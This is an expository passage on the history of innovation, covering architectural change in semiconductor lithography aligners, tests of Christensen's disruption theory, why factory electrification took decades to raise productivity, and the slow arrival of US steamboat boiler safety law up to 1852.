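| Contact | Cobilt 44 | Kasper 17 |
| Proximity | Canon 67 | Kasper 8 |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer 78 | Canon 21, Cobilt under 1 |
| First-generation stepper | GCA 55 | Perkin-Elmer 10, Canon 9, Kasper 7 |
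| Second-generation stepper | Nikon 70 | GCA 12, Perkin-Elmer under 1 |

No firm led two generations. The figures for second-generation steppers are the least settled because those machines had only recently come on sale. The count of four displaced leaders is by type of machine, and the leader in a type did not always lead the industry. Canon led in proximity aligners, but Perkin-Elmer was already the industry's largest firm when Canon's machine came into wide use in the late 1970s.

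Established firms had usually invested heavily in the next generation. Nor did they disappear at once, as Canon's fifth of the scanner market shows.

Yield jumped with the change to scanning projection, but the proximity aligner was slightly worse than its predecessor at printing fine detail. Chip makers bought every generation of aligner and used it for the same task, so there was no break in use within the industry. This leaves unexplained why firms lost know-how even though their engineers understood all or nearly all the parts of the new machines.

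### Four kinds of change

Henderson and Clark separate two questions that the terms "incremental" and "radical" combine. The first is whether an innovation replaces the core design concepts, the basic ideas behind the parts, such as using an electric motor to power a fan. The second is whether it changes how the parts are linked.

| | Core concepts stay | Core concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| Links stay | Incremental | Modular |
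| Links change | Architectural | Radical |

The paper's example is a company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated against noise. A better blade or a stronger motor would be an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning would be a radical one, because it brings in compressors, refrigerants and the engineering disciplines that go with them. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but it is smaller, and the motor sits in the room beside the blade. Motor size, blade size and airflow affect one another in new ways, and the weight of the housing may matter when it did not before. The paper's example of a modular innovation is replacing a telephone's analogue dialling device with a digital one while leaving the rest of the design alone.

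Henderson and Clark say that the boundaries between types of innovation are matters of degree, and the aligners do not all fit neatly into one type. They list "a lens or other device" to focus the image of the mask among the core concepts that never changed, but contact aligners printed the mask's shadow without focusing it. Solid State Technology's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* dates the first use of lenses in these tools to the projection scanner. Perkin-Elmer's success may therefore be partly due to a change in the know-how required, since the makers of contact aligners had never needed precision optics. The change from contact to proximity machines is a much clearer example of an architectural innovation.

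### How a firm stores what it knows about the whole product

Architectural knowledge settles into a firm's habits after a dominant design appears. Until then, designers have to think about both the parts and how to combine them, but afterwards they gain little by reconsidering the combination. Car makers, for example, stopped reconsidering the gasoline engine with each new design. The firm then divides its engineers into groups by component, and its knowledge of the links between components survives in the way those groups work. Henderson and Clark describe three places where firms keep this knowledge.

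Communication channels are one example. A fan company might hold a weekly meeting between its motor and blade groups, which report to the same supervisor, because somebody once learned that motors and blades affect each other. New staff attend the meeting without needing to know why it exists.

The groups also learn what they can ignore. Controller designers find that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop reading about materials. Henderson and Clark call this an information filter. Engineers also build up problem-solving strategies. If changing the motor and its housing made earlier fans quieter, they look there first the next time a fan is too loud.

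All of this saves effort because nobody has to think about it. The staff argue about and improve their knowledge of the components every day, but they come to act on their knowledge of the architecture and seldom discuss it.

An architectural innovation causes trouble for an established firm in two stages. First, the engineers have to notice it, which is hard because the parts look familiar. In the fan company, the motor and blade designers go on holding their weekly meeting, perhaps about the wrong things, and may find out only when a design fails. A radical innovation is easier to recognize because the firm obviously lacks the skills. Second, the engineers have to build new knowledge while some of the old is still correct, and they can't easily tell which. Firms are tempted to adjust their existing channels and filters because starting again is expensive and disruptive. An entrant also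 has to learn the new architecture, but it can organize itself around it from the start.

One car maker ran into this problem in the 1970s, when its engineers used a new high-strength steel to make a thinner, lighter hood. They designed it using their usual methods, and in tests it shook with the engine's vibration. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody at the company knew quite why.

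### Kasper and Canon

Kasper Instruments started in 1968, and by 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years its designers reduced the smallest feature its machines could print from fifteen microns to five. In 1973 Kasper also introduced the first commercial aligner that could work in proximity mode.

The gap-setting mechanism, which separates the mask and wafer, was the part that mattered. A contact aligner uses it only while the operator lines them up. During the exposure the two surfaces touch, which keeps them parallel, so a slightly inaccurate or unstable mechanism does little harm. On a proximity aligner the surfaces stay apart during the exposure, so the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and keep it parallel across the whole wafer. Its performance depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own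 design.

Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line and modified the old mechanism only slightly, but the result was too inaccurate and unstable. Nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onwards had proximity capability, but customers rarely used it.

When customers complained about accuracy, the cause could have been Kasper's gap mechanism or wafers distorted during processing. Processing had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners, and Kasper was confident in its mechanism, so it blamed processing and spent very little time on the mechanism.

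Canon then brought out its own proximity aligner, with the same components and a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper judged the machine by the criteria the company used for its own aligners, which came from its work on contact machines. The gap mechanism was not important by those criteria, so the team overlooked the improvement and concluded that Canon's aligner was "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. Kasper's sales fell steadily until the company left the industry in 1981.

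The story is persuasive because the evidence includes a specific judgement about a rival machine, not only a failure to be explained. But it is one story, and people told it years later to researchers who were already interested in architectural change. Kasper also had difficulty with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top management several times in the late 1970s. Henderson and Clark mention these problems and call the loss of architectural knowledge a critical factor in the decline, rather than its sole cause.

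Other firms made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared their scanner with the stepper and correctly forecast how the individual parts of both would improve, but did not foresee how better resists and lenses would combine to favour the stepper. GCA at first dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy of its own. Even after GCA recognized the threat, it could not match the machine. It had organized its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the optical system worked with the rest of the aligner, which was where Nikon had made its changes.

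### The limit that moved

Experts across the industry made a comparable error about the future of light itself. In 1977 they predicted that optical machines would soon reach a physical limit, after which X-rays or electron beams would have to take over. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed the calculation. The size of the smallest image that an aligner can focus is

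R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens and the resist, among other factors. A smaller R means finer detail. Experts took k₁ to be about 1.0 and NA to be no more than about 0.167. With light of 436 nanometres, R came to about 2.6 microns. The shortest wavelength that they thought practical, about 240 nanometres, gave 1.44 microns, and they took that to be the limit.

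The cap on the lens came from a second formula. An image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the wafer, the depth of focus:

D = k₂ × λ / NA²

Here k₂ is 0.5. Manufacturers wanted D to be at least three times R, as a margin for error, so 0.5λ/NA² had to be at least 3λ/NA. That means NA couldn't exceed 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

The physics was right, but three of the numbers reflected current practice. Lens makers learned to produce much larger lenses. Chip makers learned to work with a smaller margin than three to one. New resists and more capable users brought k₁ down to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research. With a k₁ of 0.8 and a numerical aperture of 0.43, the original 436-nanometre light can print features of about 0.8 microns, well below the limit experts had set for a much shorter wavelength. Meanwhile, IBM alone had put more than a billion dollars into X-ray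 lithography.

Henderson attributes the mistake to tacit knowledge built up over years of incremental work, which led people to take the performance of the time for an absolute limit. Something similar happened at Kasper, but this mistake was industry-wide. Many experts expected a radical break that did not come in those years. Meanwhile, firms took the lead from one another by rearranging the parts of the optical machines that those experts expected to disappear.

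### Christensen's explanation

Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, offered a better-known account of why good companies fail. In his theory of disruptive innovation, established firms keep improving their products for their best customers until the products do more than most buyers need. A newcomer sells a product that is worse by the usual standard but cheaper, simpler or more convenient, either to new customers or to the least demanding existing ones. The established firm could make the product too, but its best customers don't want it and the margins are low, so its managers invest elsewhere. The newcomer's product improves until it takes the main market.

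Christensen built the theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) on the hard disk industry, because its short product generations made it the closest business equivalent to the fruit flies that geneticists study. Established drive makers had led in new technologies of every sort, including radical ones, when their existing customers wanted the results, but they fell behind on simpler drives that were at first useful only in new markets.

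The idea spread far beyond its origin. Konno (2026) lists healthcare management, school administration and tourism among the fields that cite it, and notes that many executives have built it into their strategies for fear of the "innovator's dilemma". Tests of it were rare. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh carried out one in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took the 77 examples in two of Christensen's books, surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each, and didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They asked about four elements of the theory:

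- In 24 cases (31%) the experts doubted that established firms had been on any meaningful path of improvement.
- In 60 cases (78%) they didn't think the firms had gone beyond what customers needed, or were likely to.
- In 30 cases (39%) they disputed that the firms had been able to respond.
- In 29 cases (38%) the new product had not displaced the established firms.

Only seven cases (9%) had all four elements. Christensen had chosen the examples himself, so they should have favoured his theory.

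The 9% should be interpreted with care because a case has to meet four conditions, and one of them is very strict. The experts saw overshooting in only 17 cases, so at most 17 could have met all four. If the four judgements were unrelated, about four or five cases would have met them all by chance. Seven did, which is only slightly more and suggests that the elements don't tend to occur together. The result also depends on the opinions of one or a few people per case, and "more than customers need" is hard to judge. One medical expert, asked whether surgery had overshot, wondered whether that would mean too little risk of death.

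King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations in the same interviews. Some firms had old pension and labour costs that would have made them fail anyway. In at least 40% of cases, a change in economies of scale left room for only a few companies. In at least 30%, so many newcomers entered that some were bound to find the best business model. King and Baatartogtokh would use the theory to warn against short-sighted management, not to make predictions. Christensen's own record of prediction supports them. He and Joseph Bower expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace firms that stayed with the 2.5-inch size, but manufacturers later stopped making the 1.8-inch drives.

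Christensen defended his theory by arguing that statistical tests used blunt measures and that close study of cases supported him. Christensen and colleagues (2018) added that the theory's core concepts "remain widely misunderstood". That may be true of popular usage, but King and Baatartogtokh had taken the four elements from his books.

### Which account fits the aligners

Henderson and Clark's account fits much better than disruption theory. Chip makers always wanted finer features and higher yields, and never had more precision than they could use. The new machines did not enter at the low end of the market either. An aligner cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million by the early 1990s. The proximity aligner looks a little like a disruptive product, because it was worse by the usual measure and better by another, but it went to mainstream chip makers. Kasper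 offered one before Canon did, so Kasper's managers can't have ignored the idea to please their best customers.

The two theories also differ on whether established firms invest in new technologies, and the evidence on this is fairly direct. Christensen argues that these firms fail because they put their resources elsewhere. Henderson later returned to the aligner data and found that established firms invested heavily in the new technologies but got less from their spending than entrants did, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*.

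Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because they already knew it contained several examples of architectural change hurting established firms, so its history does not show that the architectural explanation is a general law. A fair test would also need to include architectural innovations that established firms handled well.

Neither account explains why these particular newcomers won. Some of them already had related experience. According to Canon (2020), the company used its camera-lens technology to develop lenses for making masks in the 1960s, and entered the aligner business in 1970. Nikon was also a camera maker. Levinthal's idea of an existing technology moving into a new domain describes these two companies better than the idea of a newcomer unburdened by old knowledge.

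Japanese firms also had outside help. Takahashi (2010) describes a public-private research association, set up in the late 1970s, that sped up work on exposure equipment and brought together engineers from chip makers and equipment makers. Nikon delivered its prototype stepper to the association. If knowledge of how aligners behave in use was scarce, regular contact with users may have been a large advantage.

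The timing of each change also depended on other industries. By Solid State Technology's count, proximity printing took the largest share of industry sales a year after its launch, though this is hard to reconcile with Henderson and Clark's dating of its spread to the late 1970s. Scanners took four years to reach the largest share, as did the first steppers, which needed new lenses and a new kind of resist. X-ray machines went on sale in 1978 but never reached the mainstream, chiefly because nobody could make suitable masks at a commercial scale.

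Adner and Kapoor studied nine generations of the equipment, from 1962 to 2005, and found that leading in a new generation gave less advantage when the difficult problems lay in complements, the products customers must use alongside the machine. The Tuck School of Business' *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* reports that in lithography, severe problems with complements eliminated the early mover's advantage entirely. Sales can't take off until complements such as the mask and resist are ready, which gives rivals time to catch up.

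## Electric motors in factories: why the gains took decades

American manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, but they waited about four decades for the large gains. Chip makers, by comparison, waited only a few years for the masks and resists that a new aligner needed. The motor was a break in know-how from the start, because it works on principles that builders of steam engines and water wheels had never needed. The break in use came in the 1910s and 1920s, when most factories switched to motors and output per hour of work began to rise far faster than before.

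### The factory under the line shaft

In most factories of the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the engine or wheel usually turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. Belts to the upper floors passed through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often built costly "belt towers" around them.

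Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running. When a shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and when the engine failed, the whole factory did. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, which the machine operators had to fill every day. They also had to shorten and relace stretched belts. Estimates of the power lost in turning the shafts ranged from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output.

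Devine took much of this from papers and discussions at engineering societies. Some of the speakers sold motors, but factory managers described the same problems.

### From one motor to hundreds

The first factories to use motors for their main drive put them where the steam engine had been. When an engineering professor visited the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, he found motors in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, powered by a dam upriver. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the same shafts and belts as before. Owners chose this "electric line shaft drive" for its cheap power. It also suited small users, because a small steam engine burned at least five times as much coal per unit of work as a large one. Some plants kept the arrangement for a very long time, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

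Group drive went further by giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In 1893 the owners of a new mill at Columbia, South Carolina, considered bids for bringing power from the river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors to turn the line shafts. General Electric's salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed seventeen motors of 65 horsepower, hung from the ceiling, each driving its own machines. The owners accepted his bid, which was the most expensive.

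With group drive, the shafts could point in any direction, so architects had more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that belts from a central shaft could hardly have served. Managers could bring related machines together in one shop, run that shop overtime without turning every shaft in the plant, and keep the other shops working if its motor failed. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts, and many insurers charged less for fire cover.

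Power savings were small by comparison. The Morris Safe Company estimated that its new plant with group drive burned 20 to 25% less coal than an older one with about the same number of tools. Fuel made up between 0.5% and 3% of total production costs, so using a quarter less saved less than 1% of those costs.

In unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Engineers at the US Government Printing Office compared this with group drive on thirteen presses. Unit drive used 12% less electricity per impression with all the presses running, and about 42% less with only five running, because the group motor still had to turn all the shafting. Devine estimates in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that a steam engine with line shafts delivered 3 to 8% of the energy in the coal to the machines at full load, compared with 10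 to 12% for unit drive with current from a power company.

The larger effects were on the work. Managers could put machines in the order of the manufacturing steps, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been. Roofs no longer had to support shafting, so builders could make them lighter and add skylights. Nobody had to oil shafts, and belts no longer threw greasy dust around the room. Machines ran at a steadier speed because there were fewer belts to slip. A growing company could add a building without rehanging its shafts, which was the main reason Scovill, a Connecticut manufacturer, made the change.

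In 1901 F. B. Crocker, the professor who had visited Ponemah, summarized reports from factory owners, who often put the gain in output at 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These owners were pleased enough with their motors to talk about them, so the average gain was probably smaller. But their estimates are consistent with the view of the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

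### What held unit drive back

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive, with a motor on each machine, to become standard for nearly all large tools, yet it became the usual method only after the First World War. One obstacle was that it required five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same work. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at the same time, so a single motor driving the group can be sized for their average demand.

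Another obstacle was that toolmakers built machines with pulleys for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. One engineer said that tools needed a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook described this as only a trend. The alternating-current motor was cheaper and simpler but ran at a fixed speed, which mattered less once factories began using specialized machines that did one job all day.

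Power companies also had to grow. Steam turbines made current cheaper, but only in large stations with many customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free to build demand. Factories bought the current for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

Much of the useful knowledge about electric factories therefore came well after the knowledge of how to build a motor. Engineers had to learn how to arrange a plant without shafts, a kind of architectural knowledge. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the change took:

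| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The first column measures motor capacity, which overstates how much of the work motors did, because unit drive needed so much spare capacity. Steam also kept growing well into the change, and the capacity of steam engines driving machinery directly rose by half between 1899 and 1909.

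In the 1920s manufacturing output rose by 64% while hours of work fell by 5% and capital grew by about 8%. Output per hour had grown at 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919. At that rate, the gain of the single decade after 1919 would have taken

ln(321.5 / 186.6) / ln(1.013) ≈ 42 years

The jump in performance was in the output of factories rather than in the motor. David and Wright's *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* finds the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. This productivity grew at less than 1% a year for about three decades, then at more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

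### David's explanation

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly despite a wave of new electronics. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the article that made this history famous, that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth was slow from 1890 to 1913, while electricity was spreading.

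In David's account, the delay was reasonable. A factory with a good steam engine, sound shafts and a building designed around them could run profitably for decades, and its owner would have gained little by scrapping it early. New plants could be electric from the start, but they were a small share of all plants in any year. Adding motors to an old plant brought only some of the benefit, because the largest gains came from the layout. The gains could therefore be small in national figures until many factories had changed over and engineers had learned to design for the new drive. Writers on computers, and more recently on AI, have cited this history as a reason to expect a long wait for gains from those technologies.

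David worked mostly with national and industry-wide totals because the government's records of individual factories for these years have been destroyed. Totals can show that motor use and productivity rose together, but not whether the factories that installed motors were the ones that improved.

### Evidence from 714 cotton mills

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used reports from North Carolina's labour department, which published details of individual factories from 1905 to 1926, including their power sources, workers and equipment. Damron linked the records of 714 cotton mills across reports. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926.

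Electrified mills were about 12% more productive than the others, measured by total factor productivity. But good managers might both run better mills and buy motors sooner, so Damron estimated

y(i,t) = α + β × Electric(i,t) + γ(i) + γ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the logarithm of productivity in mill i in year t, and Electric is 1 if the mill used electricity that year and 0 if it didn't. The term γ(i) accounts for permanent differences between mills, such as their sites, and γ(t) for whatever affected all mills in a year, such as the price of cloth. The coefficient β is the change in productivity at a mill that electrified, relative to mills that did not. It was about 9%, or 10% for output per worker. The statistical margin is wide, from roughly 1% to 17%. If managers improved in the same years that they bought motors, β would include some of the effect of better management. This is less likely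 because mills that were more productive to begin with did not electrify sooner.

Electrified mills had about 7% more spindles and 13% more horsepower per worker, but this explains little of the gain. The mills also didn't start running night shifts or making noticeably better cloth. Damron infers that the mills gained by rearranging the work. The reports don't record floor plans, so this conclusion rests on ruling out the alternatives.

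One comparison supports David more directly. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only about 3% more productive, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison does not adjust for permanent differences between mills. The mixed mills were much larger, and many of the all-electric mills were probably new, so newer buildings and equipment may explain some of the gap.

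New mills adopted electricity earlier than old ones, and after 1915 almost all new mills opened with it. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, nineteen did not, partly because three had bought an existing factory and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Among the older mills, those with steam engines were more likely to switch to electricity than those with water wheels, which cost very little to run.

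Location and capital also affected whether factories used electricity. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than the most distant group. In 1915, factories owned by corporations used electricity more often than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mostly because they had more capital. Damron also cites Fiszbein and colleagues, who found that, in American cities, energy-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants raised their productivity and used more capital per worker.

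The state's late start in textiles seems to have helped it. By 1929 its cotton mills bought 77% of their power from electric companies, against 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older. Massachusetts mills could also generate their own current, so these figures don't directly compare how electrified the two industries were. Within the mills, electrification raised the highest wages paid to men by about 4.5% and to women by about 3%, but it did not raise the lowest wages of either.

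### Whether it was really a forty-year delay

Damron's result is awkward for the larger claim about the 1920s. Suppose that every factory that changed over in that decade gained as much as the average cotton mill. Motors' share of power capacity rose by about 25 percentage points, so the effect on all manufacturing would have been

0.25 × 9% ≈ 2% over ten years

Total factor productivity growing at 5% a year rises about 63% over ten years. Even if no factory had used electricity in 1919 and every factory had used it in 1929, a 9% gain at each would account for only a small part of that rise.

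There are several ways to reconcile the two. Cotton mills may have had less to gain from a new layout than metalworking shops, where parts moved back and forth between many kinds of machine. Damron's measure also treats a mill with one large motor the same as a mill with hundreds, so it misses what an already electrified plant gained by moving from group to unit drive. It compares mills with one another, so it also leaves out any improvement that electricity brought to all of them, such as better machines from their suppliers. In earlier estimates from national data, by David and by Bakker and colleagues, electrification accounts for a quarter to a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing, which still leaves at least half to other causes.

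Growth in the 1920s appeared in almost every industry. Electric motors could explain this, since almost every industry used them, but so could a change in management. Devine mentions the historian Alfred Chandler, who dated the maturity of large companies run by salaried managers to the same years. Ford, for example, cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4 within five years. Ford credited electric motors with making modern industry possible, but he had also bought mines, forests and railways to control the flow of materials, so his case doesn't separate the effects of motors from those of management.

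The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. It was about forty years from the first factory motors in 1883 to the early 1920s, but those first motors ran on direct current and mostly produced less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors went on sale in 1892, and the power companies' generating capacity did not pass that of all industrial plants until about 1914. A mill far from a power line would have had to build its own generating station, so its delay before 1914 had little to do with habit or with steam engines too good to scrap. If counted from when most manufacturers could buy cheap current, the delay was closer to ten or fifteen years. David's account still explains well why old plants changed slowly. It is weaker support for a general rule that a major technology needs forty years, because much of that time went into inventing and building other things that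 the motor needed.

### General-purpose technologies

In a longer paper, David (1989) grouped the computer with other "general purpose engines". The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard definition in 1995. A general-purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention in those sectors more productive. The electric motor meets all three criteria. The third is the hardest to meet, and the redesigned lathe and the single-storey plant are examples of such invention.

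Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why such technologies may spread too slowly. A lathe maker gains little by redesigning its tools until customers have motors, and a customer gains less from motors until someone has redesigned the tools. Each would benefit if the other invested first, but neither collects the full return on its own investment, so both invest less than would be best for them together. Detroit Edison's free installation was one way around this problem.

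### Ding's argument about nations

If most of the gains come from use, a country might do better by spreading a technology than by inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He opposes the common view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry early and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding says the largest effects of general-purpose technologies come decades after the invention and across many sectors, so the advantage goes to the country that adopts them most widely. Wide adoption depends less on a few leading laboratories than on a large supply of ordinary engineers, and on schools and standards that help them apply the technology in each trade.

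Ding's best example is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. He doesn't give electricity the main role, because its effect on productivity came too late. Devine's figures support him, since motors supplied only a quarter of factory power capacity in 1909.

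This case is more useful to Ding than electrification would be. American companies helped invent the electrical industry and spread its products widely, so their success can't show whether inventing the technology or spreading it mattered more.

The strongest objection is that American manufacturing was already far more productive than British manufacturing in the middle of the nineteenth century, and the ratio changed little over the following decades. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared productivity in Britain, Germany and the United States sector by sector. He concluded that Germany and the United States overtook Britain largely by moving workers out of farming and by improving their relative productivity in services, rather than in manufacturing. If he is right, better methods in machine shops can't be the main reason the United States pulled ahead between 1870 and 1914.

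Ding could reply that the machine shops made the reapers that released farm workers and the typewriters that changed offices, so the technology's benefits came outside manufacturing. That is plausible and fits his claim that the gains are spread across many sectors. But he would then have to show how much of the growth in farming and services came from those machines rather than from railways, cheap land or a large domestic market. The evidence supports Ding's timing better than his explanation of national success. The large measured gains from electrification did arrive late, with wide use, but the American record alone can't show that a country could have had them without also being strong in inventing the technology.

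## Steamboat boilers: how long lawmakers took to answer a new danger

High-pressure steam brought gains on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers within a few years, while American factory owners waited decades for the full gains from electric motors. But steam also brought deadly boiler explosions, the first of them on a steamboat in 1816. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852, so the regulatory lag (the time between a new danger appearing and an effective rule against it) was 36 years.

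### High-pressure steam on the western rivers

Robert Fulton, who had started a successful steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807, launched the first Mississippi steamboat with his partner Robert Livingston in 1811. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) describes their western boats as enlarged Hudson River designs, which did badly in shallow, turbulent water. Their engines condensed low-pressure steam to create a partial vacuum. A high-pressure engine drives the piston with steam at several times atmospheric pressure, so it can be smaller and lighter for the same power. It burns more fuel, but fuel was plentiful along the rivers and capital was scarce.

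In 1816 the river captain Henry Shreve introduced the *Washington*, which had a lighter engine and a flatter bottom. According to *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019), boats of this type outperformed all others on inland rivers, and their success ruined Fulton's company. The *Washington* also suffered the first deadly boiler explosion, which Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates to its trial run near Marietta, Ohio, on June 9, 1816.

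*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts traffic on the western rivers, counting passengers and crew, at about 50 million person-miles in 1825 and 2 billion in 1852. Pilots could rely on skills from the days of keelboats and barges, but nobody on the rivers had the skills needed in the engine room. Some engineers served apprenticeships of only three months.

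### Why the existing law did not help

An injured passenger could already sue for negligence but had to show what someone had done wrong, which few could do because nobody agreed on why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that cold water entering a nearly dry boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. A court that accepted the hydrogen theory might reasonably conclude that the explosion was nobody's fault.

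Owners and crews knew little more. They had noticed that explosions went with low water and usually happened at or near a dock, but they couldn't explain either fact. On most boats the main shaft drove the pump that fed the boilers. When the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, while the crew kept the fires going to save time on departure. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal the water no longer covered. Even a passenger who proved the cause might collect nothing, since many owners were too poor to pay damages.

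Federal regulation was also in dispute. In 1824 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Gibbons v. Ogden* ended the Fulton company's monopoly in New York and confirmed Congress's authority over navigation between states. Opponents of safety rules, most of them Democrats, still argued that the Constitution protected owners' property from such interference. As late as 1841, in *United States v. Jackson*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had to rule that Congress could regulate a ferry that never left the state's waters.

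Congress mostly took up the subject after a disaster. When the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824 and killed 13 people, a member of the House proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. The resulting bill died. A ban would have been a crude remedy, because a House committee later reported more injuries from low-pressure boilers than from high-pressure ones, although the comparison doesn't allow for the number of boats of each type. A bill of 1832 addressed the cause much more directly. It would have set up federally funded inspections and forbidden crews to build up steam in a stopped boat without an adequate supply of water. It also failed, and a similar rule didn't become law for another twenty years.

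### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The 1832 bill followed a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor*, which killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830. The disaster also led the House to ask the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to do the work, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on boilers, including blowing some up in a quarry outside the city.

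The historian John G. Burke summarized the results in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. Injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. A boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.

The last result mattered most for lawmakers. If weak metal could make a boiler burst at ordinary pressure, then they needed to control the strength of the iron, the working pressure and the water level, all of which an inspector could check. But apart from publishing its report in its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, printed 10,000 copies of a study that included long extracts from the report. Langlois and colleagues see that year as the point when the causes of explosions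 became widely understood.

### The law of 1838

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, then considered the fastest boat on the rivers, exploded near Cincinnati. Brockmann's *Law Didn't Work* quotes one observer of that year's disasters: "Something must be done, or steam navigation had better never been discovered." The Senate had already passed a safety bill at President Van Buren's urging. The House now passed it too, and it became law on July 7, less than three months after the explosion.

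The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required federal judges to appoint inspectors when boat owners asked for them. An inspector had to examine the boilers every six months and certify whether they were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him five dollars for each inspection, and he earned nothing else from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. The act set no test and no limit on pressure, and even a careful look at the outside of a boiler could not reveal hidden weakness. The act also required owners to hire "experienced and skilful" engineers, but gave no criteria for judging their skill.

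Another clause required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This kept the pressure down but did not replace the water in the boiler, and the escaping steam used up more of it. The bill of 1832 had dealt with the water supply directly.

The rest of the act relied on punishment and lawsuits. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor for manslaughter. In civil cases, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so victims did not have to prove the cause. Victims still brought few suits, partly because of attitudes at the time towards going to court and partly because many owners had no money.

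Proposals to fix the act soon followed. *A Bill To amend an act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 1844, would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. Another bill would have required two disinterested witnesses at every inspection.

### The inspection system of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a new inspection system for passenger steamers. The President appointed nine salaried supervising inspectors, who met every year to agree on rules. Local officials chose an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers for each main port. If one local board refused a boat its certificate, the owner could not try another until he had fixed the fault.

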